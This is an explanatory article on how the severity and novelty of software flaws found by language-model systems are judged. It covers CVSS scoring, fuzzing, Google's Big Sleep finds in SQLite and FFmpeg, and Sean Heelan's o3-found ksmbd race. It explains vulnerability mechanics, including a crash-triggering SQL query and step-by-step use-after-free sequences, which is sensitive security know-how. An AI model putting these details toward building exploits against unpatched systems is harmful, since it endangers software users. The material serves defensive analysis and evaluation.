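# How severe and how new are the software vulnerabilities found by language models, 2024–2026

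## How a software flaw's severity and novelty are judged

Since 2024, developers and researchers have credited systems built on large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with finding previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. The early cases came one at a time, beginning with a flaw in the SQLite database engine in October 2024, but by 2026 the counts ran into the thousands. Announcements often call these flaws serious and new, but each word can mean several things in computer security. A flaw can have an official identifier and a high severity score even if no attacker can reach it. A previously unreported flaw may also belong to a type that programmers have known about for decades.

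A bug is any flaw in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not allow. For example, a bug that lets a stranger read the appointments in someone's calendar is a vulnerability, but one that only makes the calendar show the wrong weekday is not. Many vulnerabilities receive a public identifier under the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), such as CVE-2025-37899. The identifier is only a name, and having one does not mean a flaw is serious.

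Many of the flaws credited to language models are memory-safety errors, which are common in C and C++ programs because programmers manage memory by hand in those languages. In an out-of-bounds write, a program reserves room for ten values, then writes an eleventh or writes before the first. The stray value overwrites whatever is stored there, which may be harmless padding or the address of the code the program will run next. An out-of-bounds read is the same error made while reading, so it leaks data instead of overwriting it. In a use-after-free, the program frees a piece of memory but keeps using its old address. If an attacker has since filled that memory with data of their choosing, the program treats that data as its own. *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a use-after-free in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside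 the Linux kernel. One connection could log off and free a user record while another was still using it.

### What fuzzing finds and what it misses

Fuzzing is the main automated method for finding memory errors. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random, runs the program on each variant and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new code to modify in the next round. Developers usually add a sanitizer, extra checking code that stops the program at the first illegal memory access, because many memory errors do no visible damage on their own. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for important open-source projects. Finding a memory error in a project is therefore more impressive if the project has been fuzzed for a long time, but how much more depends on what the fuzzers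 tested.

A fuzzer tests only the code that its harness calls. The harness is a small program, usually written by hand, that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. Even years of fuzzing won't test a component if nobody has written a harness for it or if the test build leaves it out. OSS-Fuzz's build, for example, left out the SQLite extension in which Google's AI system found a flaw.

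Strict input formats also limit fuzzers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, points out that the fuzzer AFL is poorly suited to a text language such as SQL, because most random changes produce invalid text, which the parser rejects before the deeper code runs. Checksums and encryption have a similar effect. Even when inputs get through, a fuzzer can run a flawed line of code without trying the one value that triggers the flaw, and a fuzzer guided by code coverage is not steered toward trying more values on a line it has already reached.

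Timing errors are hard to find because the input may be ordinary. The ksmbd flaw needs two connections to act in a particular order within a short interval, so the same messages could be sent thousands of times and trigger it only once. Logic errors are harder still. A program that fails to check a password doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss the error unless someone first writes a rule that defines a wrong result.

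### From a crash to an exploit

Fuzzers, and often language models, produce a proof of concept, which is an input that shows the flaw is real, frequently just by crashing the program. An exploit is a working attack that gains the attacker something, and developing one can take much more work. The attacker needs a way to deliver the input, such as a network message or a file that the victim opens. If the flaw overwrites memory, the attacker also needs some control over what is written and where. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker may need a second flaw that leaks an address. Other defences detect overwritten memory or prevent data from running as code. Browsers also confine the code that handles web pages to a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that code still needs a way to escape the sandbox. The attack must also work reliably enough to be worth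 trying.

Test builds often contain assertions, which are checks that halt the program when one of the programmer's assumptions turns out to be false. A failed assertion shows that something is wrong, but not how severe the flaw is. Released builds commonly omit assertions, so the same input might do nothing, crash the program or corrupt memory in a way that an attacker can use. Someone has to run the input on a release build to find out which.

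Whether a crash counts as a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and inputs it promises to defend against. For example, a command-line tool might crash when its user types a very long option. That user can already run any program they like on the machine, so the crash gains them nothing, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project, who decides whether to accept a report) may reasonably file it as an ordinary bug. But if a website runs the tool and passes visitors' text to that option, a stranger can trigger the same crash. The person who reports a crash and the maintainer can therefore agree on what the code does but disagree on whether the crash is a vulnerability.

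### The CVSS score

The standard measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident-response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* defines eight base metrics. The scorer answers a question for each metric, and every answer except the one for Scope has a fixed numerical value.

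| Metric | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where can the attacker act? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Must conditions outside the attacker's control hold? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.5 if Scope changes) |
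| User Interaction (UI) | Must another person do something? | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness or service is lost? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

When the damage stays within one security boundary, the calculation is:

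- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if Impact is 0)

If Scope changes, Impact becomes 7.52 × (S − 0.029) − 3.25 × (S − 0.02)¹⁵, where S is the expression in square brackets above. The sum of Impact and Exploitability is then multiplied by 1.08 before the cap and the rounding. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

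A single answer can change the base score considerably. A flaw that anyone on the internet can use to take over a program completely, without a login or a click by the victim, has an Impact of 5.87, an Exploitability of 3.89 and a base score of 9.8, which is critical. If the attacker first has to win a race between two threads, Attack Complexity becomes high and the score drops to 8.1. If a victim has to click on something, the score is 8.8. If the flaw can only crash the program, Confidentiality and Integrity fall to none and the score is 7.5. A malicious file that takes over the program that opens it scores 7.8, and one that only crashes the program scores 5.5. So a scorer who sees a crash and believes that a skilled attacker could turn it into control of the program will add more than two points because of that belief.

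FIRST's rules mostly raise severity scores. The scorer assumes the reasonable worst case across different installations and an attacker who knows the target well. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, the scorer assumes the software is configured that way, so a flaw in an optional feature that almost nobody switches on is scored as if everybody had. One rule lowers scores by counting only what the attacker gains. If an attacker could already read the data and the flaw also lets them write to it, the scorer counts only the loss of integrity.

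Whether an exploit exists has little effect on a flaw's severity score. FIRST's optional adjustment for exploit maturity multiplies the base score by 0.91 if no exploit exists or the exploit is only theoretical, 0.94 for a proof of concept, 0.97 for code that works in most situations, and 1 for reliable or automated attacks. If no exploit existed for the flaw scored 9.8 above, its score would fall to 9.0, which is still critical. Most organisations publish only the base score, and NVD provides no other kind.

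FIRST's working group based the formula's constants on its own judgement of severity, not on data about attacks. It sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels and then, with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the constants until the formula roughly reproduced those levels, accepting errors of up to half a point. Scores are therefore best read as an approximation of the group's ranking, and the difference between 7.4 and 7.8 is probably not worth arguing about, though the difference between 5.5 and 9.8 is. FIRST has since issued *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, which drops Scope and adds a metric for the conditions an attack requires, but research on scoring disagreements mostly concerns version 3.1.

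### Who gives the score, and why they disagree

Several parties may score the same flaw. The finder often proposes a rating in the report or announcement, and the maintainer accepts or changes it. FIRST expects the base score to come from the organisation that maintains the product. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation permitted to issue CVE identifiers, may publish a score with the identifier. Vendors, open-source projects, security researchers and bug-bounty platforms can all be Numbering Authorities. NVD may add its own score. Distributors, which package open-source software for their own users (as Linux distributions do), may publish another rating for the version they ship.

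*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined 43,997 vulnerabilities that both NVD and a numbering authority had scored, and found conflicting scores for 26,931 of them, about 61%. Vendors' odds of disagreeing with NVD were 1.9 times those of other authorities, and researchers' odds were 9.8 times. Where they disagreed, vendors tended to score about 1.2 points higher than NVD and researchers about 1.1 points lower. The researchers' lower scores are only weak evidence against the suspicion that finders inflate their scores, because few finders are numbering authorities and all the factors in the paper's model together explained only about 12% of the variation in the size of the gap.

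Some differences between severity scores are legitimate. A numbering authority told Zhang and colleagues that a distribution may turn on a protection by default that the original project leaves off, which makes a lower score correct for the distribution's users. Other differences come from missing information. NVD's analysts said they may score the worst case when a description lacks a key detail. Bug-bounty platforms differed from NVD especially often on the impact metrics, and the paper suggests one plausible explanation is that people seeking rewards emphasise the damage their finds could do.

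People can score the same flaw differently under CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 196 CVSS users each rated four flaws of common types. Their answers on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope were inconsistent even for out-of-bounds writes, which headed the 2022 list of most dangerous software weaknesses. When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. Most participants still called CVSS useful. The volunteers may not represent all scorers, but these inconsistencies make CVSS a weak basis for ranking two flaws with similar scores.

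Recent finds may not get a second severity score from NVD. NVD built up a backlog from early 2024, and its page for the ksmbd flaw had no NVD score, only a note that the assessment was pending. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, then announced that from 15 April 2026 NVD would no longer routinely add its own score where the numbering authority had supplied one. It reported that CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. If a project issues its own CVEs, the score in NVD may now be the project's own.

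### Three meanings of "new"

A flaw may be new to the software's maintainers. This is the sense of "new" behind the term "zero-day", which means a vulnerability with no fix available when someone finds or uses it. Maintainers can usually tell whether a flaw is new to them by checking their records, although two finders may report the same flaw within days of each other, and a fix may already be in the development version awaiting release.

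A flaw may be new in the sense that existing tools missed it, but why they missed it matters more. If no fuzzing harness reached the code, the finding exposes a gap in testing, and a fuzzer with a new harness might have found the flaw within minutes. If fuzzers ran the right code for years and still missed the flaw, that is better evidence that the language model can do something they can't. The flaw's age doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a simple error can survive for decades in code that nobody tests.

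A flaw may also be of a new kind, meaning that it requires a category or an attack technique nobody had described. This is by far the rarest claim. An out-of-bounds write, for example, is a known kind of flaw even when it appears in an unfamiliar place. A flaw does not have to be new in this sense to be severe. A close copy of an old flaw can do as much damage as the original, and Project Zero notes that attackers keep exploiting variants of flaws that vendors have already patched.

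### Five questions for each case

Five questions keep these matters apart.

1. Is it real? A maintainer's confirmation and a fix are the best evidence. A reproducible crash comes next, and a model's explanation of what might go wrong counts for little without either.
2. Is it in released code that an attacker can reach? A flaw that the developers fix before any release endangers no ordinary user, and the project's threat model decides which inputs count as an attacker's.
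3. Was an exploit shown? If so, it matters whether it ran against a normal build with the usual defences on, and whether a person or the model built it.
4. Why was it missed? The answer may be an absent harness, a strict format, a rare timing, an error that causes no crash, or simply that nobody had looked.
5. Who rated its severity? A finder's "critical", a maintainer's "low" and a database's 9.8 may all refer to one flaw, under different assumptions about who is attacking it and how the software is set up.

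## The SQLite flaw found by Google's Big Sleep

SQLite is the most widely deployed open-source database engine, and developers build it into other programs. In early October 2024, Google researchers reported a memory error in SQLite that their AI agent, Big Sleep, had found. Google Project Zero, which runs the agent jointly with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, announced the discovery that November. The team believed it was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. These qualifications matter because Team Atlanta, an entrant in a US government contest, had used its own system to find a SQLite bug earlier that year, but that bug was a null-pointer dereference, which usually does no more than crash the program.

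### How the agent searched

Big Sleep is a language model, in this case Gemini 1.5 Pro, connected to tools for browsing source code and running a program in a debugger. The team used it on SQLite for variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from a flaw that someone has already fixed and looks for similar ones. The programmer may well have made the same mistake elsewhere, and the fix may cover only the reported case. The team thought this suited current language models better than an open-ended search because the model starts from a definite theory.

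The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and manually removed trivial and documentation-only changes. They then gave the agent a change's description and the exact lines it had altered, and asked it to check the current code for related problems that remained unfixed.

The successful run started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which use code to produce their rows on demand. The agent first suspected that SQLite might still mishandle conditions shared between two alternatives joined by OR. It adapted a test from the change, but the test needed an extension that the team's build lacked, so it produced only an error message. The agent then searched the code for virtual tables that the build did include, chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers, and wrote queries against it until the program crashed.

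The crash had little to do with the original theory. Until then, the agent's notes had mentioned only "incorrect constraint handling". After the crash, the agent explained the flaw precisely, except that it swapped the numbers of two columns, which did not affect the result. It also wrote a short query that triggers the flaw: `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`. The team remarked that human researchers also often start with one idea and end up with a slightly different bug.

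The team did not publish how many changes it tried or how many runs found nothing or raised a false alarm. The find therefore shows that the agent could succeed at this task, but not how often it did.

### What goes wrong in the code

When a query filters a virtual table, SQLite passes the filters, which it calls constraints, to a function that plans an efficient way to answer the query. For `generate_series`, that function is `seriesBestIndex`. Each constraint includes a column number. Real columns are numbered from 0, and −1 stands for the rowid, the number SQLite uses to identify a row.

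For each constraint, `seriesBestIndex` subtracts 1 from the column number, so that the start, stop and step columns become 0, 1 and 2. It uses the result as a position in `aIdx`, an array of seven integers on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its local variables. If the constraint is an equality, such as "step = 1", the function stores the constraint's place in the list of constraints at that position.

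The function did not account for constraints on the rowid. Such a constraint gave an array index of −1 − 1 = −2, so the function wrote to a position two entries before the start of the array, or eight bytes before it with four-byte integers.

The team gave the agent a build with assertions switched on. One of them checked that the position lay between 0 and 2, so the program stopped before the stray write, and the agent reported a failed assertion. The researchers then tested a release build, which lacks this check. There the write replaced the lower half of `pConstraint`, the pointer that the loop uses to find the next constraint, so the function read from the wrong address on its next pass. The team called this "likely exploitable" and warned that the effect would vary with the compiler and its settings.

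The function writes only the constraint's place in the list, a small integer, so the attacker has little control over the address that the damaged pointer leads to. If nothing is stored there, the program crashes. If the attacker could put their own data at that address, the function would read a false column number from it and write to the stack position that number implied, but the value written would still be a small integer. The team published no exploit, so whether an attacker could have taken control of the program remains a matter of expert judgement.

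### Did fuzzers miss it?

Existing fuzzing did not find the flaw, mostly because it never ran the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the `generate_series` extension. A second harness, `fuzzingshell.c`, contained a copy of `seriesBestIndex` from before the error was introduced. A public configuration for the fuzzer AFL did cover the same command-line program that the agent tested, but few people seem to have used it.

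The team then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, following SQLite's own instructions. They pointed AFL at the command-line program and checked that the sample inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. The team also tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the two words to the dictionary AFL uses to build new inputs. They concluded that AFL finds the flaw quickly only if one of the samples is already very close to the crashing query. A query with a constraint on the step column runs nearly the same lines as a query with one on the rowid, so AFL gets little feedback that it is getting closer.

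This test is better evidence than the gaps in the harnesses, but it was small. It used 150 CPU-hours, equivalent to one processor core running for a little over six days, while OSS-Fuzz tests projects continuously. AFL also wastes most of its attempts on invalid SQL, and the team itself thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

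The flaw's recent origin also weakens the claim that it survived years of testing. SQLite has a long history of fuzzing, but this error was in unreleased code and the older copy of the function did not contain it, so fuzzers had little time to find it.

### How severe the 2024 flaw was

SQLite's developers fixed the error on the day they received the report, within hours according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. No official release contained the flaw, so ordinary users were never at risk.

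If the flaw had reached a release, its severity would have depended on who could send queries to the affected code. SQLite's command-line program includes the `generate_series` extension, but an application that embeds the SQLite library has it only if its developers add it. Someone running queries in the command-line program on their own machine gains little by corrupting its memory, so an attacker would have needed an application that included the extension and ran SQL from untrusted users. Such applications may exist, but they would be a small share of those that use SQLite.

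ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* incorrectly reported that the researchers considered the flaw hard to exploit. The researchers had used "not trivial" to describe how hard it is for a human reader to work out which query would trigger the flaw. ITPro's headline also described the vulnerability as "in the wild", a phrase that security researchers normally reserve for flaws that attackers are using.

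### CVE-2025-6965, the flaw that attackers reportedly knew

In July 2025 Google said that only attackers had known of a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, and that Big Sleep had found it before they could use it. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, as saying he believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an effort to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. Google told the outlet that its threat-intelligence analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not identify the flaw, so they passed the few clues they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it.

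People therefore supplied the knowledge that a flaw existed and at least some hint of where to look. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The announcement gave the agent a more prominent role.

Outsiders cannot verify Google's claim that attackers were about to use the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details. SecurityWeek could not establish what information the agent had received or how Google knew that an attack was coming. It also found no reports of attackers ever exploiting a SQLite flaw, and no SQLite entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which is known to be incomplete. The lack of reported attacks is consistent with Google's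 claim that it stopped this one before it happened. If attackers were about to use the flaw, it was new to SQLite's developers but somebody else had found it first.

CVE-2025-6965 did reach users. It affects every version of SQLite before 3.50.2, which the developers released in late June 2025. The flaw occurs when a query contains more aggregate terms (calculations such as sums and counts) than there are columns available. MITRE's record lists it as a numeric truncation, in which a number loses its upper digits because the program stores it in too small a space. Many other products include SQLite, and Siemens has added some of its industrial software to the record's list of affected products.

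Google publicly called the flaw critical, but as the numbering authority it scored the flaw 7.2 on CVSS version 4.0, which is high, one level below critical. It rated the attack complexity as high and indicated that an attack required particular conditions in the target. It also set the optional field for the supplier's urgency rating to green, which means reduced urgency.

SQLite's developers described the flaw even more modestly, writing in their advisory that an attacker who can inject SQL of their choosing into an application might be able to cause a read past the end of an array. Such a read would normally risk exposing data or crashing the program, but Google rated the loss of integrity high and the loss of confidentiality low. Both descriptions could be right if SQLite then uses the misread value when it writes to memory, but Google has not explained its ratings. In an assessment dated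 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

### Big Sleep's reports to FFmpeg

In early August 2025 Google announced about 20 Big Sleep findings in open-source projects, including FFmpeg, the volunteer-run software for decoding audio and video that browsers, media players and YouTube rely on. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Google's public tracker listed most of the FFmpeg entries as low or medium severity.

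FFmpeg's change log confirms that at least some of the errors were real. In July 2025, Michael Niedermayer, a long-standing FFmpeg developer, fixed a write past the end of an array and credited Big Sleep with finding it (Niedermayer, 2025, *avcodec/sanm*). He traced the error to an earlier change in the same code, so it was a recent mistake. On the same day he fixed CVE-2025-59728, which Big Sleep also found, in the code that reads manifests for the streaming format MPEG-DASH. FFmpeg added a "/" to the end of a string without reserving room for it, which pushed the zero byte that marks the end of the string one place beyond the buffer. The Linux distribution openSUSE carried the patch for this flaw, and Red Hat rates its severity as high (*FFmpeg*, 2025).

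That flaw concerns a format in everyday use, but the public argument was about a much more obscure one. CVE-2025-59734 is in the decoder for SANM, a video format that the games company LucasArts used in the 1990s. A SANM file can contain an instruction to store the next frame and a later instruction to fetch it back. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) sets out what happens in older versions of the format if the stored frame has an invalid size:

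1. The decoder skips the frame but reports no error, so it stores the frame's raw data anyway.
2. When the file asks for the frame back, the decoder shifts the frame's position and tries to decode it again.
3. This time the size passes, and the decoder sets up new buffers. In doing so it frees the memory that holds the stored frame, although it still has the old address.
4. The decoder reads from the freed memory, and finally restores the frame's original position by writing four bytes into it.

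The last step is the dangerous one because it may damage the memory allocator's records of free space. The four bytes appear to come from the file, so an attacker could choose them, though they always land at the same offset in the freed block. An attacker would still need to build the rest of the exploit. CISA had recorded no exploitation two days after the entry appeared.

OSS-Fuzz was already testing this decoder with a harness made for SANM, and three days before Google's report, Niedermayer fixed an out-of-bounds access it had found. CVE-2025-59734 is therefore better evidence that Big Sleep can find errors that fuzzing misses than the 2024 SQLite flaw is. To trigger the 2025 flaw, a file has to contain the store instruction, a bad frame and the fetch instruction in the right order, and a fuzzer that changes bytes at random may take a long time to produce such a file. OSS-Fuzz might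 still have found the flaw with more time.

### The developers' objections and Google's case

FFmpeg's developers accepted the flaw as real. Google filed its report on 20 August 2025, and the next day Niedermayer (2025), in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, proposed a fix for what he called a "write after free". Manuel Lauss, the volunteer who had been working on the decoder, wrote a different fix the same evening, and the project adopted it within hours.

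The dispute began more than two months later, after the CVE record was public. Rudra (2025) reports in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* that FFmpeg asked on X whether trillion-dollar companies should run AI on "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix what it finds. The developers pointed out that the code existed to play the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. Their main demand was that Google send a patch with each report.

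The history of this decoder shows how much work reports like these create for maintainers. Niedermayer's fix for the OSS-Fuzz error added a check on frame sizes and positions. Two days later Lauss (2025), in *avcodec/sanm*, reported that the check broke videos from the first *Rebel Assault* game and that another change had broken a second part of the decoder. He explained that genuine game files read outside their own image area, by eight rows of pixels in the worst case he had seen, so a developer cannot simply reject every file that does so. Lauss rewrote the code, and two days after that he also had to deal with Big Sleep's report. According to PiunikaWeb, FFmpeg says this kind of pressure drove away one of its most brilliant engineers. PiunikaWeb also cites Nick Wellnhofer, the maintainer of the XML library libxml2, who complained about the unpaid hours he spent on third-party security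 reports.

FFmpeg's second complaint was about the deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) gives developers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, or 30 days after a fix if the fix comes within the 90 days. From 29 July 2025, Google added a notice, about a week after each report, naming the project and the date on which the deadline expires. Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, wrongly describes the policy as disclosing vulnerabilities within a week. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for Project Zero, promised to hold back technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline. He also acknowledged that the notices might bring unwelcome attention to some developers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

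Google's reason for the notices fits FFmpeg rather well. Willis argued that a fix by the original developers does not protect anyone until the companies and distributions that ship the software pick it up, and that an early notice tells them to watch for it. Most people get FFmpeg through such companies and distributions. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) page lists the releases from 16.04 to 24.04, and also 25.10, as left unfixed because the changes were "too intrusive", although FFmpeg's developers had fixed the flaw within about a day. That speed also supports the developers' side, since a 90-day deadline can hardly have been what made them act.

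Google's defenders also argued that the flaws exist whether or not Google reports them, and that attackers with similar AI tools would soon find them. Jacobs cites Dan Lorenc of the software-security company Chainguard, who regards publishing vulnerability information as a public good even when it burdens maintainers. Google was already finding flaws for FFmpeg's developers to fix before Big Sleep. Google (2014) described a two-year fuzzing campaign that led to more than a thousand fixes in FFmpeg, and Niedermayer wrote the first of them in January 2012.

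The game's age has little bearing on the danger. An attacker would write a malicious file from scratch, and checking whether a file is in SANM format is enough to trigger the flaw, so the victim doesn't need the game. A website that passes uploaded videos to FFmpeg might be exposed, but only if its FFmpeg build includes the decoder.

Google's score is harder to defend. Jacobs calls the flaw a "medium-impact" bug, but Google's entry in the CVE record gives it 8.7, near the top of the high range. Google based that score on the judgment that the flaw could cause a high loss of confidentiality and integrity, both in FFmpeg and in other systems, but no loss of availability. The last part is strange for an error whose most likely result is a crash. Red Hat's FFmpeg entry also rates the flaw high, but it repeats Google's description word for word and so may not reflect a separate investigation.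 On the published evidence, the developers were wrong to call a real memory error slop, but Google had shown only that the flaw corrupts a block of memory, which is much less than its score implies.

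## The Linux ksmbd flaw found with o3

In spring 2025, Sean Heelan, a security researcher, found a flaw in the Linux kernel by sending source code and instructions to o3, a language model from OpenAI. Unlike Big Sleep, which could browse code, run a program and observe crashes, o3 had no tools. Heelan (2025), *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, is more informative than most accounts because he first measured how often o3 found a flaw he already knew about, and he published the failures.

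### The file server and the known flaw

ksmbd uses SMB, the protocol by which Windows computers share folders. Samba, the older SMB server for Linux, runs as an ordinary program, but ksmbd is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who takes over its memory controls the whole machine.

Heelan had been searching ksmbd for flaws by hand, partly to take a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released o3, he used one of his finds as a test. CVE-2025-37778 is a use-after-free in the code for Kerberos, a login system common in company networks. It arises as follows:

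1. A client logs in, and ksmbd creates a session. The session holds a pointer, `sess->user`, to a record of who the user is.
2. The client sends another login request for the same session. Because the session is already valid, ksmbd frees the old user record and expects the login code to supply a new one.
3. The client makes this second login fail before the code supplies the new record.
4. The pointer still holds the old address, and ksmbd reads the freed record while it deals with the failed login.

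To find the flaw, a reader has to work out how to reach step 2 with a valid session, notice that the login code can return early, and spot the later use. Heelan judged the flaw neither trivial nor very complicated. He could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes, and a reader would have to go through about 3,300 lines of code to follow it.

### One hundred runs on a flaw he already knew

Heelan gave o3 the code that handles the login command and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. He added the code that reads network packets and opens and closes connections, so the model would not have to guess how ksmbd sets up its data. The code totaled about 27,000 tokens (word fragments).

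Heelan's instructions also narrowed the search. In the main prompt, *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he told the model to look for dangling pointers that lead to use-after-free flaws and to check its reasoning before reporting one. In a background note in his *o3_finds_cve-2025-37899* repository, he explained that attackers connect over TCP and that ksmbd can process requests concurrently. He had not tested whether his wording helped, and told readers to "consider it equivalent to me saying a prayer".

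Heelan ran the same query 100 times. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug. He counted another 28 reports as false positives, or three to four for each correct report. He doesn't explain why these figures add up to 102, but the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but 8 successes for o3 against 3 for Sonnet 3.7 is weak evidence for that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in five. The test also covers only one flaw.

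Heelan then tried a harder test that was closer to how an automated tool might work. He gave o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and also ran this test 100 times. The model found the Kerberos flaw in only one run. In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, took this to mean that o3 found the new flaw in one run of 100. Heelan doesn't state the number directly, but he puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which would fit two useful reports in 100 runs. If o3 finds the flaw in 1% of runs, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs is about 63%, so Heelan may have been somewhat lucky. He doesn't give the number of false positives in the larger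 experiment.

He also doesn't give a price. The two o3 experiments together used about 12.7 million input tokens, plus output tokens. His own time was probably more important. He chose the program, the type of flaw and the code to include, and he set the call depth to three because the known flaw needed it. He then read the reports, recognised the correct one and wrote the fix. A researcher who knew ksmbd less well might have discarded it along with the wrong ones.

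One commenter on the post argued that the find was unsurprising because the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was testing for. Both flaws do free the same user record too early, and the prompt asked for this type of error. But Heelan did not tell o3 about the Kerberos flaw, and the new one depends on two connections acting at once, which the Kerberos flaw does not. Heelan replied that researchers can treat a language model like a fuzzer, as a source of many guesses, provided they can check them. He checked o3's guesses himself.

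### How the logoff flaw arises

The SMB protocol allows a client to attach a second connection to an existing session, for example to move data over two network links. ksmbd may then have two threads, or independent streams of work, using one session at the same time. The flaw needs the following sequence:

1. A client logs in over connection 1 and attaches connection 2 to the same session.
2. The client sends an ordinary request, such as a file write, over connection 2. A thread starts work on it and registers that it is using the session, so that no other thread will free the session itself. It doesn't register that it is using the user record.
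3. The client sends a logoff over connection 1. A second thread waits for the other requests on connection 1 to finish, but not for those on connection 2.
4. The second thread frees the user record and then sets `sess->user` to zero.
5. The first thread, still busy with the write, looks up the user.

The result depends on when step 5 happens. If the first thread uses the old address after the second thread frees the record, it reads memory that ksmbd may have reused. If the first thread fetches the pointer after the second sets it to zero, it can crash the kernel by following a null pointer. o3's report described both outcomes and claimed that the first could let an attacker run code in the kernel.

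The report also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the Kerberos flaw, setting `sess->user` to zero after the free, was inadequate. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another connection can use the record in the short interval between the free and the reset. Heelan reread o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some contained the same mistake and others identified the problem. The kernel developers later merged a second Kerberos fix together with the one for the logoff flaw.

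Heelan wrote the logoff fix himself, deleting the four lines that freed the record and cleared the pointer. Namjae Jeon, a ksmbd developer, approved it, and Steve French committed it on 25 April 2025, almost a month before Heelan's post. The merge note for the batch, Torvalds's *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*, refers to "potential use after frees". Heelan does not describe triggering the race on a running server, so the evidence that the flaw is real is the code itself and the developers' decision to change it. This is good evidence, but a crash would have been stronger.

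CVE-2025-37899 was new to the developers, but they knew this kind of error, and the flaw is best understood as a gap left by earlier repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, had described a race between the same login and logoff commands in *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023). Jeon's *ksmbd* patch addressed a logoff on one connection that freed data still in use on another. A later fix by Jeon added the count that protects the session in step 2, but the user record had no such protection. Heelan had reported a use-after-free involving several connections to one session, which Jeon also fixed.

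Heelan believed this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw that required reasoning about concurrent connections and the objects they share. His claim is plausible, though he limited it to cases he knew of.

### Why fuzzing has trouble with this race

As with other timing errors, a fuzzer can send every message needed to trigger this race and still miss it, because the logoff must arrive while the other connection's request is at a particular point in its processing. If the timing is slightly off, a memory checker reports nothing, because it detects a use of freed memory only when one happens.

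The security firm Doyensec ran the kernel fuzzer syzkaller against ksmbd for weeks. According to Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025), its researchers wrote a grammar for every supported SMB command, extracted session and file numbers from the server's replies to use in later messages, and switched on optional features, including support for several connections per session. The fuzzer reached about 60% of the server's code and 70% of the file that contains the logoff handler. It found 23 bugs, most of them memory errors and several of them races.

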